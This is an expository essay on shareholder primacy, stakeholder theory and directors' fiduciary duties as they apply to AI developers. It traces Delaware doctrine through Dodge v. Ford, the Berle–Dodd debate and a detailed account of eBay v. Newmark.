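# Shareholder Primacy, Stakeholder Theory and Directors' Duties at AI Companies

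## Corporations, directors' duties and the companies that build AI

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors must, or should, run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Stakeholder theory, the rival view, holds that directors should also serve employees, customers, communities and others whom the company affects, for their own sake. The dispute is much older than artificial intelligence, but it is unusually important at AI developers because several of their leaders have warned that the technology could do very great harm, and reducing that risk can cost money. A developer may exercise restraint, meaning that it forgoes profit for safety, by pausing the training of a model, withholding a finished one or refusing a customer. Most of the large developers are ordinary for-profit corporations, and many people believe that the law forbids their directors to exercise such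 restraint.

### Who decides what

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its shareholders. It holds property, signs contracts and answers lawsuits in its own name. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they do not owe the corporation's debts. A share normally carries a vote and a claim on whatever is left after the company pays everyone else, but a company can separate the two. When the AI developer Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors bought about 1.13 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid the same price for about 313 million Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class A share has one vote, while a Class N share has none except where the law requires it.

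Shareholders decide few matters directly. They elect the directors and vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the company's founding document. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists a typical agenda of electing twelve directors, ratifying the auditor and voting on ten shareholder proposals. One proposal was for a report on the oversight of AI data use, and the board recommended a vote against it. Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board may lawfully disregard even one that wins a majority.

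The directors, acting together as a board, have the power to manage the company or to direct those who manage it. Shareholders who dislike a decision can replace the directors but cannot give them orders. The board appoints, pays and dismisses the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business from day to day. At an AI company, the officers will usually decide when to train or release a model, while the board supervises them and steps in on the largest questions.

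The way a board pays its officers also affects how much restraint the company shows. The *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, describes the award that the board's compensation committee made to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in March 2026. Two tranches, each with a target value of $63 million, depend on how Alphabet's total shareholder return compares with that of the other S&P 100 companies. They would give Pichai a reason to care about the share price even if corporate law gave no weight to profit.

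### Why the state of incorporation matters

In the United States, companies form under state law, and the founders may pick a state in which the company does no business. Under the internal affairs doctrine, that state's law governs the relations among shareholders, directors and officers, wherever the company has its offices. Most large American companies have chosen Delaware, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that Anthropic did too. Delaware has a specialised business court without juries, the Court of Chancery, and a body of precedent that judges in other states often consult.

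The doctrine does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, and set Meta's share at $4.2 million, according to the conference presentation *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). Meta's Delaware incorporation did not protect it from a claim of negligent product design in a California court. If a shareholder had sued Meta's directors over the same design choices, Delaware law would have determined what the directors owed the company.

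### The duties of directors

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages another's property. Officers owe the same duties, and controlling shareholders sometimes do.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. Delaware courts find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. In the best-known example, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with no written analysis of its value. A year later, the state's legislature allowed companies to adopt charter provisions that exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of care. Most large companies have done so, and their directors now face little personal financial risk for carelessness alone.

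The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In practice, applying it often means policing conflicts of interest. Alphabet, for instance, licenses hangar space at Moffett Airfield to a company owned by an affiliate of Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder and Alphabet director. Alphabet charged that company about $8.4 million between the start of 2025 and March 2026. The board's audit committee compared the price with market rates and judged the terms fair. Under Alphabet's policy, committee members may not vote on deals in which they have an interest.

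The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, not a third duty alongside care and loyalty. A director can breach it without gaining financially. In a case decided the same year over a severance payment at the Walt Disney Company, the court said that a director acts in bad faith by intentionally breaking the law, consciously ignoring a known duty, or intentionally acting for some purpose other than the company's best interests.

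That last item can make restraint legally risky. Directors act for the company when they hold back a model because its release might bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But if they concede that the company will never gain from the delay and order it purely for the public's sake, they give a shareholder an argument against them, even though the delay may cost the company the same amount in both cases. Charter waivers do not cover bad faith either, so directors in the second case could in principle owe damages.

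Washington and Texas impose duties of broadly similar shape, though their statutes differ in wording and their courts have decided far fewer cases.

### How shareholders enforce them

Members of the public harmed by an AI system cannot sue its maker's directors for breach of fiduciary duty, though they may have other claims. Enforcement falls almost entirely to shareholders, who can bring two kinds of lawsuit. In a direct suit, shareholders sue over harm to themselves, such as the loss of a vote or an unfair price in a merger. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors, and any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware courts tell the two apart by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. A claim that a training pause had cost the company revenue would be derivative, because the company suffers the loss and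 shareholders are affected only through the value of their shares.

Since a derivative claim belongs to the company, the board ordinarily decides whether to bring it. A shareholder must therefore first demand that the board sue, or show that a demand would be futile. Delaware's current test for futility comes from a 2021 case about Facebook, as Meta was then called. The board had approved a plan to issue non-voting shares, which would have let Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan after spending more than $20 million on its defence. It then paid more than $68 million towards the plaintiffs' legal fees. A pension fund brought a derivative suit to make the directors repay the money. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld its dismissal because the fund had not made a demand and could not disqualify at least half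 of the board. To disqualify a director, the fund had to show that he or she had gained personally from the alleged wrong, faced a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacked independence from someone who met either of those conditions.

A suit over a safety decision would probably run into the same obstacle. Directors who turn down revenue seldom profit personally from doing so, and a charter waiver removes most of their liability for carelessness. A shareholder who objected to a pause would then have to ask the board that ordered it to bring the suit.

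A 2025 Texas statute also lets listed companies bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set fraction of the company, up to 3%. The rocket and AI company SpaceX is a Texas corporation and had about 13.6 billion shares outstanding in October, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). A 3% threshold at SpaceX would require a holding of about 407 million shares. That holding would be worth about $55 billion at $135 a share, the June offering price given in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

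### Three standards of review

If a suit survives these hurdles, the outcome depends heavily on how strictly the court examines the decision. Delaware's standards form a ladder.

- The business judgment rule is the lowest rung and the default. The court presumes that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company's benefit, and unless the plaintiff rebuts this it does not second-guess them.
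- Enhanced scrutiny applies mainly when a board resists a takeover or sells control of the company. The directors must show that what they did was reasonable.
- Entire fairness is the top rung, for decisions made under a conflict of interest, such as a deal between a company and the shareholder who controls it. The conflicted decision-makers must prove that both the process and the price were fair.

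When disinterested directors decide to delay a model, courts start with the business judgment rule, the most deferential standard of review. A plaintiff's lawyers will spend much of their effort arguing for a stricter standard.

### The developers

The main AI developers differ in legal form, state and control structure. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) and Meta's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* both list Delaware as the state of incorporation, but two of the eight companies below are incorporated elsewhere.

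| Developer | Legal form | State | Who holds voting control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Founders Larry Page (27.4% of votes) and Sergey Brin (25.3%), if they vote together |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Washington | No controlling shareholder |
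| Amazon | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | No controlling shareholder |
| Nvidia | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | No controlling shareholder |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Founder Elon Musk (about 82.4% of votes on completion of the June 2026 offering) |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors |
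| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Split: a trust elects most directors; the founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote |

Ownership is a poor guide to control in several of these companies. OpenAI's foundation holds about 26% of the company's equity and Microsoft about 27%, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, but the foundation chooses the board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors through a special class of stock. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share of another class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' special share has any claim on profits.

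xAI, which makes the Grok models, was a Nevada public benefit corporation for about a year in 2023 and 2024, then became an ordinary corporation. SpaceX, a Texas company controlled by Musk, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now owns the models.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. They must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

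*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes the leading AI labs as converging on this form. That is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, but xAI moved away from it, and the other five companies in the table are ordinary corporations. The presentation is more persuasive in saying that the form "confers discretion without directing its exercise", since a board allowed to weigh safety against profit may still choose profit.

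Directors of ordinary corporations have no such express permission. Suppose the board of Alphabet or Microsoft had a finished model that it expected to earn billions but thought too dangerous to release. Does the law allow the directors to give up the money? If boards in that position release their models anyway, is the law the reason, or is it something else?

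## The dispute over whom a corporation should serve

Lawyers and economists have argued for about a century over whether directors may give up profit for the public's sake. They are often answering different questions. Some ask what the law requires of directors, some ask what a court could enforce, and others ask which rule would be best. A law professor might believe, without contradiction, that directors have a duty to pursue profit, that courts will almost never find them in breach of it, and that the legislature should repeal it.

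### Dodge v. Ford

The most famous case on the subject began as a quarrel over dividends. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company finished its most prosperous year with nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, the majority shareholder, intended to keep paying a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year and reinvest the rest of the profit. He planned to roughly double the plant, build a smelter for iron ore and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could sell every car it made at the old price. On 600,000 cars, the price cut would give up at least $48 million a year in revenue. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued to force a special dividend and stop the expansion.

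Henry Ford hurt his defence by saying that his ambition was "to employ still more men, to spread the benefits of this industrial system". In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), Justice Ostrander, writing for the Michigan Supreme Court, concluded that Ford thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. A business corporation, Ostrander wrote, is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. He did not object to incidental generosity, such as a hospital for employees, but he distinguished it from a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

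The court ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million. But it lifted the trial court's ban on the expansion, because the larger business might eventually be profitable and "the judges are not business experts". Ostrander treated the dividend differently because ruling on it required no such forecast. Even if the company had paid for the whole expansion at once, it would have had nearly $30 million left.

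The distinction between ends and means has shaped the debate ever since. An AI developer that tests a model to avoid lawsuits treats public safety as a means to profit. If it keeps testing when it no longer expects the company to benefit, it treats safety as an end.

Scholars disagree about how much of Ostrander's opinion is binding law. Lynn Stout, a law professor and the best-known critic of shareholder primacy, dismissed the passage on profit as an offhand remark that the court did not need to decide the case. Bainbridge (2022), in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, replies that the passage was part of the holding and is still good law. The end of the opinion partly supports Stout, because Ostrander assumed there that the expansion served the shareholders and ordered the dividend anyway. Either way, a Michigan decision does not bind Delaware courts.

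Ford may also have been less charitable than he sounded. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that the spending was part of a business strategy to strengthen Ford's monopoly and share its profits with the workforce, and that explaining the strategy openly would have endangered it. If Roe is right, the court mistook a business plan for philanthropy. Directors today, by contrast, have an incentive to justify charitable spending as good for the business.

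### Berle and Dodd

In 1931 Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued that managers hold their powers in trust for the shareholders. He worried about managers who enriched themselves in companies whose shareholders were too scattered to watch them. E. Merrick Dodd, a law professor at Harvard, shared that worry but thought it was a mistake to conclude that companies exist only for shareholders' profit.

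Dodd (1932) argued in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* that the law permits business mainly because business serves the community. The law already required railways to serve all customers at reasonable rates, and public opinion was coming to expect "a social service as well as a profit-making function" from companies in general. An owner who ran the business could respond to that expectation. In a large corporation, however, many shareholders had never seen the property that produced their dividends, so only the managers could respond. If the law forbade them to, nobody in an incorporated business could lawfully do what the public expected of it. Dodd's solution was to treat the corporation as an institution in its own right, which could hold itself to professional standards as a doctor might.

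Dodd distinguished this from the milder claim that treating workers well is profitable in the long run. That claim, now called enlightened shareholder value, requires no change in directors' duties. He also doubted that his own proposal would work, because managers might be too close to investors, less scrupulous competitors might make restraint unworkable, and a duty to serve conflicting groups might give managers dangerous powers. He left these doubts unresolved because he was asking only whether the law forbade the attempt.

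Berle's reply, later in 1932, was chiefly about enforcement. He accepted Dodd's argument as economics and social theory, but he saw no sign that managers were behaving like public servants and no mechanism to make them do so. If lawyers weakened managers' duty to shareholders before they had an enforceable substitute, managers would answer to nobody. The two men's views were therefore closer than their reputations suggest, and Bratton and Wachter (2008), in *Shareholder Primacy's Corporatist Origins*, call it a mistake to trace shareholder primacy to Berle and corporate social responsibility to Dodd. In 1954, a year after New Jersey's highest court upheld a company's $1,500 gift to Princeton University, Berle conceded that events had settled the argument in Dodd's favour, at least for the time being.

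His objection still has force at public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, where outsiders cannot enforce the directors' duty to consider them.

### Friedman and Freeman

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for profit in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to use the proceeds, which is a job for elected officials. His argument is partly moral, about what employees owe their employers, and partly political, about who should make public choices. He did not base it on any statute or court decision. He accepted spending that served the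 company's long-run interest, though he disliked managers calling it social responsibility.

The argument works best when shareholders can take their dividends and do the good themselves. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales object that companies can sometimes prevent harm far more cheaply than anyone can repair it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter that applies their work to AI companies, gives the example that not burning coal is more efficient than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should serve shareholders' welfare, including their moral preferences, and not only the value of their shares. The objection seems especially strong for a dangerous AI model, since shareholders could not use their dividends to undo a catastrophe. But it still puts shareholders first, so it would give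 a company whose shareholders cared only about money no reason to avoid causing harm.

R. Edward Freeman, a management scholar, gave stakeholder theory its standard form in *Strategic Management* (1984). He defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who "can affect or is affected by the achievement of the organization's objectives". Much of the book is practical advice that a believer in shareholder primacy could accept, such as that managers will plan badly if they ignore a group with the power to disrupt their plans. Freeman and the sociologist William Evan later drew on Kant to argue that a company may not treat the people it affects merely as means, which put the theory in conflict with shareholder primacy.

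A board that withholds an AI model may protect the public while disappointing customers and reducing the value of employees' shares. Stakeholder theory has no agreed way to weigh these effects, which was the economist Michael Jensen's main complaint about it. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two law professors, doubt that corporate leaders would use the extra discretion the theory gives them to help stakeholders.

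### Shareholder primacy as a division of labour

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman defended shareholder primacy in *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001) without claiming that shareholders matter more than other people. They argued that contracts and regulation protect workers, customers and neighbours better than seats on the board would. If a company that pollutes or sells unsafe products must pay for the damage, managers pursuing profit will be more careful. Shareholder returns also give outsiders a simple measure of how well managers are doing. Hansmann and Kraakman believed that the rival systems had failed and that informed opinion had largely converged on shareholder primacy.

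Their argument is about incentives, and it depends on adequate protection from outside the company. An employee can negotiate with an AI company or leave it. But someone harmed by a criminal using the company's model never had a contract with the company, and depends on regulators and the courts. If legislators are slow to understand the technology, or understand it poorly, profit-seeking directors will have too little reason to prevent such harm.

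*The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (Lipton, 2025) explains how shareholder primacy won acceptance. After the Second World War, Americans broadly trusted corporate managers and expected them to run companies for the community's benefit, proving capitalism superior to communism. Business scandals in the 1960s and 1970s damaged that trust. Shareholder primacy then took hold, in large part as a compromise to keep politics out of business, under which managers would pursue returns and voters would decide social questions through government. This also suited Delaware, which has 0.3% of the country's population but could write corporate law for much of the nation because its judges seemed to be applying a neutral standard.

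Lipton thinks the compromise was bound to fail because the public will tolerate great corporate power only if it can see that the power is controlled and does some good. As a result, she argues, social questions keep returning as disputes about shareholder value. She points to partisan fights over environmental investing and over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, after which some companies threatened to leave Delaware and the legislature rewrote parts of its law. The Tesla case is weaker evidence than the investment disputes, since an executive who loses a lawsuit over his own pay has reason to want another state's law regardless of its theory of corporate purpose. Still, the habit Lipton describes is familiar, as when a board justifies a safety measure by its effect on long-term returns and so turns a question about public risk into one about shareholder value.

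### Does Delaware law require profit?

In 1999, Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout challenged shareholder primacy as an account of existing law with their team-production theory. In their account, investors, executives and employees all put money or effort into a company and could not easily move that investment elsewhere. An engineer, for example, may spend years learning systems that no other employer uses. Because these groups produce things together, they cannot say in advance who will deserve which share, and any one group that controlled the company could exploit the others. Blair and Stout argued that the participants solve this problem by giving control to a board that none of them commands. This would explain why shareholders cannot give directors orders and why courts protect directors' decisions so strongly.

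The theory fits those rules well, but it has trouble explaining why ordinary corporations leave elections and lawsuits to shareholders. A board that depends on shareholders for its seats has a reason to favor them, which makes it an odd choice to settle disputes neutrally.

Stout put the legal claim more bluntly in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), writing that American corporate law has never required directors of public companies to maximise share price or shareholder wealth. She wrote that they may aim to protect employees or serve the public, so long as they do not enrich themselves. Her opening example is the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which killed eleven people. Delay on BP's well cost an estimated $1 million a day, and BP and its contractors skipped standard safety procedures to save money. After the explosion, BP's market value fell by nearly $100 billion.

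This is a good argument for caution, but it does not show that directors may sacrifice profit. On Stout's figures, a full year's delay would have cost about $365 million. Shareholders would have gained from the delay if it had reduced the chance of a $100 billion loss by as little as 0.4 percentage points, so even a strict believer in shareholder primacy would have told BP to wait.

Leo Strine, then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, took the opposite view of the law in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015). In his account, directors have discretion over how to run the company but "must make stockholder welfare their sole end". They may help other groups only where doing so also serves the shareholders. He inferred this largely from the fact that Delaware's statute gives only shareholders the power to vote and to sue.

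Strine's *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II* (2017) replied to Lyman Johnson and David Millon, two law professors who read Delaware law as leaving corporate purpose open. Strine disagreed with that reading but agreed with them about what the law ought to be. He feared that people would not press for reform if scholars assured them that the law already allowed what they wanted.

The Delaware decisions support Strine, though less decisively than their language suggests. In a 2005 case about Toys "R" Us, which Lipton quotes, the Court of Chancery called shareholders the only group whose interests are "an end, rather than an instrument, of the corporate form". Strine wrote that opinion himself, and it concerned the sale of the company, when directors have an unusually strict duty to get shareholders a good price. That makes it weaker evidence about everyday decisions. But Stout's side cannot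 cite a leading Delaware case that upholds a decision the directors admitted would leave shareholders worse off.

Stout's case is much stronger on enforcement, because the business judgment rule protects most decisions and directors can nearly always describe some future benefit. Even defenders of shareholder primacy accept this. In a debate over the Ford case, *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008), Jonathan Macey of Yale defended shareholder wealth maximisation as an ethical requirement even where enforcing it is practically impossible.

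An unenforceable duty can still affect behaviour if directors believe it binds them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports Hart and Zingales's view that boards choose profit over social aims partly because they believe the law obliges them to. If so, a better understanding of the law might change some decisions even if the law stayed the same.

### How much profit directors may give up

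Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005) that managers have always had some discretion to give up profits for the public good. Part of this discretion is a side effect of the business judgment rule, because courts that do not second-guess business decisions cannot tell which ones sacrifice profits. The law grants the rest explicitly. For example, state statutes let companies give to charity without proof that each gift will be profitable.

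Elhauge also thought the discretion desirable, for a reason close to Dodd's. Someone who owns a small factory and poisons a river must face the neighbours and live with the guilt. Shareholders in a large company seldom know what it is doing and feel little responsibility for it. If managers had to do whatever made those shareholders richest, corporations would behave worse than people who run their own businesses. Discretion lets managers, who do know what the company is doing, respond to social and moral pressure. It does not guarantee that they will respond well. For example, a manager surrounded by people who admire speed may feel pressure to release a model early.

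Competition and the stock market limit this discretion by discouraging large sacrifices of profit, and the law allows only reasonable ones. In 1969 Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld a corporate gift worth $528,000, using the federal tax limit on deductible donations, then 5% of a company's taxable income, as a guide to what was reasonable. Elhauge's argument therefore firmly supports a developer that funds safety research with a small fraction of its profits, but it gives less support to a board that wants to abandon its most valuable product indefinitely and can offer no business reason.

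### Where the two camps agree

For an ordinary Delaware corporation, Stout's and Strine's positions lead to the same result in most situations an AI company's board is likely to face.

| What the board does | Stout | Strine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays for safety tests to avoid lawsuits and lost customers | Lawful | Lawful |
| Withholds a model because it honestly expects the company to gain in the long run | Lawful | Lawful |
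| Withholds a model and admits that shareholders will never gain | Lawful, if the directors do not enrich themselves | Breach of duty |
| Sells control of the company for cash | Must seek the best price | Must seek the best price |

They differ only in the third row, and few boards will place themselves in that situation. Directors who want to withhold a model out of concern for the public will usually also believe that a disaster would damage the company, and their lawyers will advise them to record that belief. In such cases the duty may affect the minutes more than the decision. Henry Ford didn't take that precaution, and neither did the controlling shareholders of craigslist, who openly rejected profit as their goal and lost part of a Delaware case over it in 2010.

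## The craigslist ruling on profit and corporate culture

craigslist, the classified-advertising website, began in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. It became the most widely used site of its kind in the United States while employing about 34 people in an old Victorian house. Nearly all its advertisements were free, and its only income came from fees for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, ran it largely as a community service. It was nevertheless an ordinary for-profit corporation, and in 2004 they let in a shareholder that wanted to make much more money from it.

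The lawsuit that followed is the closest modern Delaware counterpart to the Ford case. Newmark and Buckmaster tried to use a takeover defence to protect a culture that did not put profit first. The founders of an AI company might want to protect a commitment to safety in the same way.

### How eBay became a shareholder

In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, William Chandler (2010), then chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, traced the dispute to a minority shareholder, Phillip Knowlton. In 2002 Knowlton began demanding that craigslist charge for more of its services. When Newmark and Buckmaster resisted, he offered his shares to outsiders. eBay, which hoped eventually to own all of craigslist, paid $32 million to replace him as a shareholder. Knowlton received $16 million, and Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each. From August 2004 Newmark held 42.6% of the shares,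 Buckmaster 29% and eBay 28.4%. Newmark and Buckmaster agreed to vote for each other as directors, which gave them control of the board.

The shareholders' agreement let eBay compete with craigslist, but if eBay opened a job-listings site in the United States and did not withdraw within 90 days, it would lose its veto over harmful changes to the charter and over new share issues. In return, it could sell its craigslist shares to anyone. Until then, Newmark and Buckmaster had a right of first refusal, which let them buy the shares by matching an outsider's offer.

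On 29 June 2007 eBay launched a rival classifieds site, Kijiji, in 220 American cities. Evidence at the trial suggested that eBay had used confidential craigslist figures to develop it. Buckmaster asked eBay to give up its shares, but eBay's chief executive, Meg Whitman, refused and offered to buy the rest of craigslist. Newmark and Buckmaster then consulted lawyers for six months and, at the start of 2008, adopted three measures without warning eBay. eBay sued that April.

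### Three measures and three standards of review

Chandler judged each measure separately, and the case happened to need every rung of Delaware's ladder of standards.

| Measure | Effect on eBay | Standard of review | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison pill | Could not buy more shares or sell its stake to a single buyer | Enhanced scrutiny | Cancelled |
| Staggered board | Could no longer be sure of electing a director | Business judgment rule | Upheld |
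| New shares in exchange for a right of first refusal | Had to restrict its shares or see its stake shrink | Entire fairness | Cancelled |

The pill would take effect if eBay, Newmark or Buckmaster acquired another 0.01% of the company, or if anyone else reached 15%. The other shareholders could then buy two new shares for each one they held, at $0.00005 a share, which would dilute the acquirer's stake. Voss notes in *The eBay Decision*, a law-firm memorandum, that no Delaware court had previously examined a pill at a privately owned company. Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny anyway, because directors of any company can misuse a pill. Newmark and Buckmaster therefore had to show that they had reasonably perceived a threat to craigslist and that the pill was a proportionate response.

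The threat they described would arise only after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay, which would charge for more of the site and abandon its public-service mission. They relied on a 1989 case in which Delaware's courts had accepted the magazine publisher Time Inc.'s defence of its corporate culture, where the independence of its journalism was at stake. Chandler read that case narrowly, writing that protecting a culture had to lead at some point to value for shareholders and could not be an end in itself. Borrowing a phrase from the trial judge in the Time case, he asked whether craigslist had a "palpable, distinctive, and advantageous" culture that produced such value.

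Newmark and Buckmaster failed to prove that craigslist's culture made it more profitable. Buckmaster had testified that the company's success rested on its community mission, and Chandler himself described how that might be true: free advertisements attracted a vast number of users, and employers and property brokers then paid to reach them. But he called this a sales tactic, not a culture. The two men made no serious attempt to show that refusing to charge for more of the site increased its profits, and there was no evidence that they had compared other strategies when they adopted the poison pill. Chandler found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing.

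He added that the pill would have failed even if the culture had deserved protection. The two men could run the site as they liked while they kept their majority, whoever owned eBay's shares, so limiting eBay's share sales in 2008 did little about a danger that might be decades away. This part of his reasoning is less convincing, because the pill also made it harder for eBay to buy the heirs' shares, which the two men said they feared. But heirs with a majority of the votes could probably have elected directors willing to cancel it.

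The staggered board survived, partly because of the voting arithmetic. craigslist had used cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes on one candidate. When all three seats were up for election, eBay's 28.4% stake let it cast about 85 votes for one candidate for every 100 shares in the company (28.4 × 3), while Newmark and Buckmaster could give three candidates only about 72 each. eBay was therefore certain of one seat. The new rules put only one seat up for election each year, so Newmark and Buckmaster, who together held a majority of the shares, could win every seat.

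Chandler did not regard this change as a takeover defence, since Newmark and Buckmaster would fill two of the three seats with or without it. eBay argued that the court should review the change for entire fairness because it hurt only eBay and the directors had acted in bad faith. Chandler rejected both arguments. The two men made no money from the change, and Delaware law does not entitle minority shareholders to a seat on the board. eBay had also agreed in 2004 to give up its veto over the charter if it chose to compete with craigslist. The business judgment rule therefore applied, and the directors needed only a rational business purpose. Keeping a competitor out of confidential board meetings was enough, even if the directors could have done it another way.

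The third measure offered shareholders one new share for every five on which they gave craigslist a right of first refusal. Newmark and Buckmaster made the offer as directors and accepted it as shareholders, so they had to prove that it was entirely fair. The two men gave up very little under terms that looked equal, because they already held such rights over each other's shares, while eBay would have had to restrict shares it had just become free to sell. eBay declined, and its stake fell from 28.4% to 24.9%, slightly below the 25% it would have needed to elect a director under the old voting system. Chandler concluded that the price was unfair and that the two men were trying to choose their fellow shareholders for personal and sentimental reasons.

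He cancelled the pill and the new shares but did not make Newmark or Buckmaster pay eBay's legal costs. He accepted that both men had believed the measures were lawful.

### What the case decided about profit

In the ruling's best-known passage, near the end of the discussion of the pill, Chandler wrote that he admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but that a for-profit corporation was not "an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends", at least when other shareholders wanted a return. Directors who choose that form must promote the company's value for its shareholders' benefit, he wrote, and "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He added that if the two men had been the only shareholders, nobody would have had grounds to object.

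He did not order craigslist to charge more, sell advertising space or pay a dividend, none of which eBay had requested. Strine (2012) observes in *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea That For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit* that the low prices were the core of the disagreement but not the subject of the lawsuit. In the Ford case, by contrast, the shareholders asked for a dividend and got one.

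A suit over craigslist's prices would have been much harder to win. Chandler wrote that under the business judgment rule his court would not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture would ultimately benefit shareholders. The ruling does not settle whether Newmark and Buckmaster would still have lost if they had insisted that they made no such judgment.

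The ruling settles that directors may not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximising shareholders' wealth. Chandler gave this as one of his grounds for cancelling the pill, writing that the defence failed "both factually and legally", so it is hard to dismiss as an aside. If his more general remarks about what the corporate form requires are taken to cover everyday decisions about prices or products, they went further than he needed to decide the case. Chandler was a trial judge, so his rulings do not bind the Delaware Supreme Court.

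### How readers have understood it

Many readers took the ruling as a general command to maximise profit. Senator Al Franken had claimed that a corporation commits malfeasance if it does not do everything it legally can to maximise profits, and the lawyer Maxwell Kennerly said Franken was right in the title of his Litigation and Trial post, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). But Kennerly did not welcome the result. He thought eBay knew about craigslist's unusual idea of a for-profit company when it bought its shares and should not have been able to complain.

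Franken's claim goes too far, even judging by this opinion. Chandler would have let a board pay high wages because it thought they would help the company in the long run, even though such a board would not be doing everything it legally could to raise profits.

Strine, who sat on the same court, defended a more careful version of the firm reading. He thought nothing in the passage on profit should have surprised lawyers, and he compared the case closely with Ford's. In both, the plaintiff was a competitor as well as a shareholder, and the person in charge openly put another aim ahead of profit. Strine argued that Henry Ford, by doing so, made it impossible for the court to defer to his judgment. Advocates of companies with social missions responded to the craigslist ruling by urging such companies not to incorporate in Delaware. Strine called this hyperbole, and thought it better for the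 public to recognise that corporations will pursue profit and to regulate them accordingly.

The comparison with Ford has a weakness. Newmark and Buckmaster lost the protection of the business judgment rule because they had adopted a poison pill, not because they confessed to an improper aim. The pill triggered enhanced scrutiny, which put the burden of proof on them from the start.

Three commentaries support a narrower reading of the ruling. Boatright (2017), in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*, argues that the result reflected unusual features of the case that craigslist and similar companies could have avoided. In his view, even a legal requirement to maximise shareholder value may leave room for social responsibility, and perhaps for preserving a culture like craigslist's. An article in the *American University Business Law Review* (volume 2, issue 1) would limit the ruling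 to takeover defences and conflicts of interest. Richards, Layton & Finger's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) likewise presents it as guidance on takeover defences at private companies, though the firm had represented Newmark and Buckmaster and had some reason to play down their defeat.

One unusual feature of the case was that craigslist had so few shareholders. Open Casebook's *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* explains that in such companies personal relationships matter more and unhappy shareholders have no public market to sell in. A poison pill that kept eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer therefore did more harm than it would have at a listed company.

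The staggered board is the best evidence for the narrow reading. The two directors adopted it on the same day as the pill and with the same views about profit, but Chandler upheld it because they needed only a rational business reason for it. If running a company for the community were itself a breach that tainted every decision, he probably would not have upheld it.

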